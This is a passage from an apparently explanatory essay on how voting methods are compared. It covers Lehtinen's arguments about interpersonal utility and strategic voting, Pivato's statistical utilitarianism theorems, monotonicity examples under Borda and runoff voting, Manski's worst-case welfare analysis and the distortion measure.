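Some voting theorists reject score voting because they think it compares utilities between people, which they consider impossible. In 1953 the economist Clifford Hildreth argued that majority voting makes such comparisons too, since it weighs the number who gain against the number who lose. Lehtinen thinks both sides confuse votes with utilities. A counting rule adds marks on ballots, and strategic voters' marks needn't match their utilities. Voters also can't use a ballot to compare their own stakes with anyone else's. Voters' utilities are compared only when someone judges the result, and those utilities are the same whatever voting method is used.

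Lehtinen concludes that we can compare methods fairly if we test them all on the same voters with the same utilities. We don't need to measure real voters' utilities for this, because the researcher makes up the utilities. Lehtinen adds that critics of this approach would have the same problem with rankings, since strategic voters may misreport those too, and so nobody knows the true rankings in a real election.

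The five-voter election meets Lehtinen's condition in both columns of the table, because plurality and score voting are compared on the same utilities within each column. The condition stops a researcher from giving one method an easier electorate than another, but whoever sets the units can still decide which method ranks higher.

Lehtinen does limit the choice of units, arguing that no voter's utility should count more than twice as much as another's, because otherwise it would be hard to justify giving each person one vote. This rules out tripling, but a much smaller multiple also reverses the result. If the three voters' units are k times as large as the others', A's total is 3k and B's is 1.8k + 2, so A is ahead once k exceeds 5/3. At the limit of k = 2, A leads by 6 to 5.6.

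A better reply is that nobody ranks methods by one election. Lehtinen's simulations use many random sets of utilities, and so far the results have stayed the same when the way utilities are compared between voters changed. We should expect this if the size of a voter's utility unit is unrelated to whom the voter supports.

In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) proves that in a large enough electorate, the candidate with the highest total observed utility is very likely to be close to the best. The theorem assumes that each voter has an unknown exchange rate, which converts that voter's utilities into a common unit. The rates vary independently and have an expected value of 1, and the observed utilities may also contain random errors. In one example, utilities lie between −9 and 9 and the exchange rates have a standard deviation as large as their average. With 600,000 voters, there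 is at least a 99% chance that the chosen candidate's average utility is within 0.2 of the highest possible.

But an expected value of 1 for every voter means the units are already right on average. The errors don't cancel if one side typically has more at stake, like the voters facing deportation in the earlier example. A simulation that draws units without regard to opinions leaves out this case.

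Pivato also proves, under further statistical assumptions, that the Borda count, approval voting and Condorcet methods come close to the utilitarian winner in large electorates. If those assumptions hold, the ranking of methods matters less, because several of them would elect equally good candidates almost all the time.

### Axioms and strategic voters

The traditional way to compare methods without comparing voters is to ask which axioms they satisfy. One such axiom, monotonicity, says that moving a winning candidate up on a ballot should never make that candidate lose. The Borda count satisfies it, but a runoff between the top two doesn't. Lehtinen argues that such differences disappear once voters are strategic, and illustrates this with 11 voters:

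| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABC |
| 4 | BCA |
| 3 | CAB |
| 1 | CBA |

In the runoff, A has the fewest first places and drops out, and B beats C by 7 to 4. Suppose the last voter comes to prefer B to C and ranks B first. A and C now tie for second place with three votes each. If A wins the tie, A goes on to beat B by 6 to 5, so B loses the election after gaining a supporter. But this voter likes A least and can prevent that result by still voting for C in the first round, so a strategic voter wouldn't cause the violation.

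The Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, and B and C tie at 12 points in the original election. C wins if one of the four BCA voters moves C into first place and the other ballots stay the same. But the three ABC voters like C least, so they can respond by ranking B first. B then wins by 14 points to 13, and C loses after moving up on a ballot, when it had tied before.

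Lehtinen concludes that judging methods by axioms that only some common methods satisfy is deeply problematic, since strategic voters can produce violations under all of these methods. Lehtinen has no general proof of this and exempts some axioms, such as the requirement that a method treat all voters alike.

The example doesn't quite refute the view that the Borda count is monotonic, because monotonicity concerns only what happens when one ballot changes and the others stay the same. A defender can say that C lost because other people changed their votes. Lehtinen would answer that voters care about the result, whatever caused it. Even so, a violation that is possible under two methods may be common under one and rare under the other.

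We could estimate those frequencies by simulation without a common unit of utility, because changing a voter's unit doesn't change that voter's best ballot. So someone who rejects comparisons of utility between people can still study how often a method rewards strategic voting or breaks an axiom, but they can't say which winner produces more utility.

### How much utility a method can lose

We can ask what is the worst that could happen given the votes, instead of averaging over invented elections. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, does this for a choice between a current policy and a proposed one. He assumes that everyone votes honestly and that all utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1.

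Suppose the current policy gives everyone 0.6, and 55% vote for the proposal. The proposal must be worth between 0.6 and 1 to its supporters and between 0 and 0.6 to its opponents. Its average utility is between 0.33 and 0.82, so we can't tell whether it is better than the current policy. Adopting it could lose up to 0.27, while rejecting it could lose up to 0.22. Someone who wants to keep the largest possible loss as small as possible should reject it, even though a majority supports it. Manski shows that this person should adopt a proposal only if its share of the vote is larger than the average utility of the current policy, which here means more than 60%.

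Computer scientists use a similar measure, called distortion, for elections with any number of candidates. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, define it as the highest possible ratio between the best candidate's total utility and the winner's. They follow the usual convention that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Score voting then has a distortion of 1 if voters report these utilities honestly, while plurality can do much worse:

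| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the first voter names A, the second B and the third C, and A wins the tie. B's total utility is 11/6 and A's is 1/3, so the ratio is 5.5, the largest possible with three candidates. With m candidates, plurality's distortion is 1 + m²/2.

Dividing voters into districts can make even honest score voting perform badly. If we replace each voter in the table with a district of identical voters, each district may elect a different candidate. If A again wins the tie between them, score voting's distortion is also 5.5. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that plurality's distortion rises to 21.25 with three equal districts and three candidates.

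Such cases need unlikely combinations of utilities and ties, so some newer work studies averages instead. One rule, binomial voting, converts ranks into points. If utilities are drawn at random from a distribution between 0 and 1, the expected total utility of its winner is at least the best possible total multiplied by half the distribution's median. For a uniform distribution, whose median is 1/2, that is at least a quarter of the best possible total.

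Distortion depends on how we compare utilities between voters. On the scale from 0 to 1, B's total is 1.27 times A's, but if we rescale the five voters' utilities so that each voter's add up to 1, it is 1.67 times A's. Distortion also depends on where each voter's zero is, which choices between lotteries don't determine. If we add 1 to all the utilities in the original table, the totals become 8 for A and 8.8 for B. The regret from electing A is still 0.8, but the ratio falls from 1.27 to 1.1.
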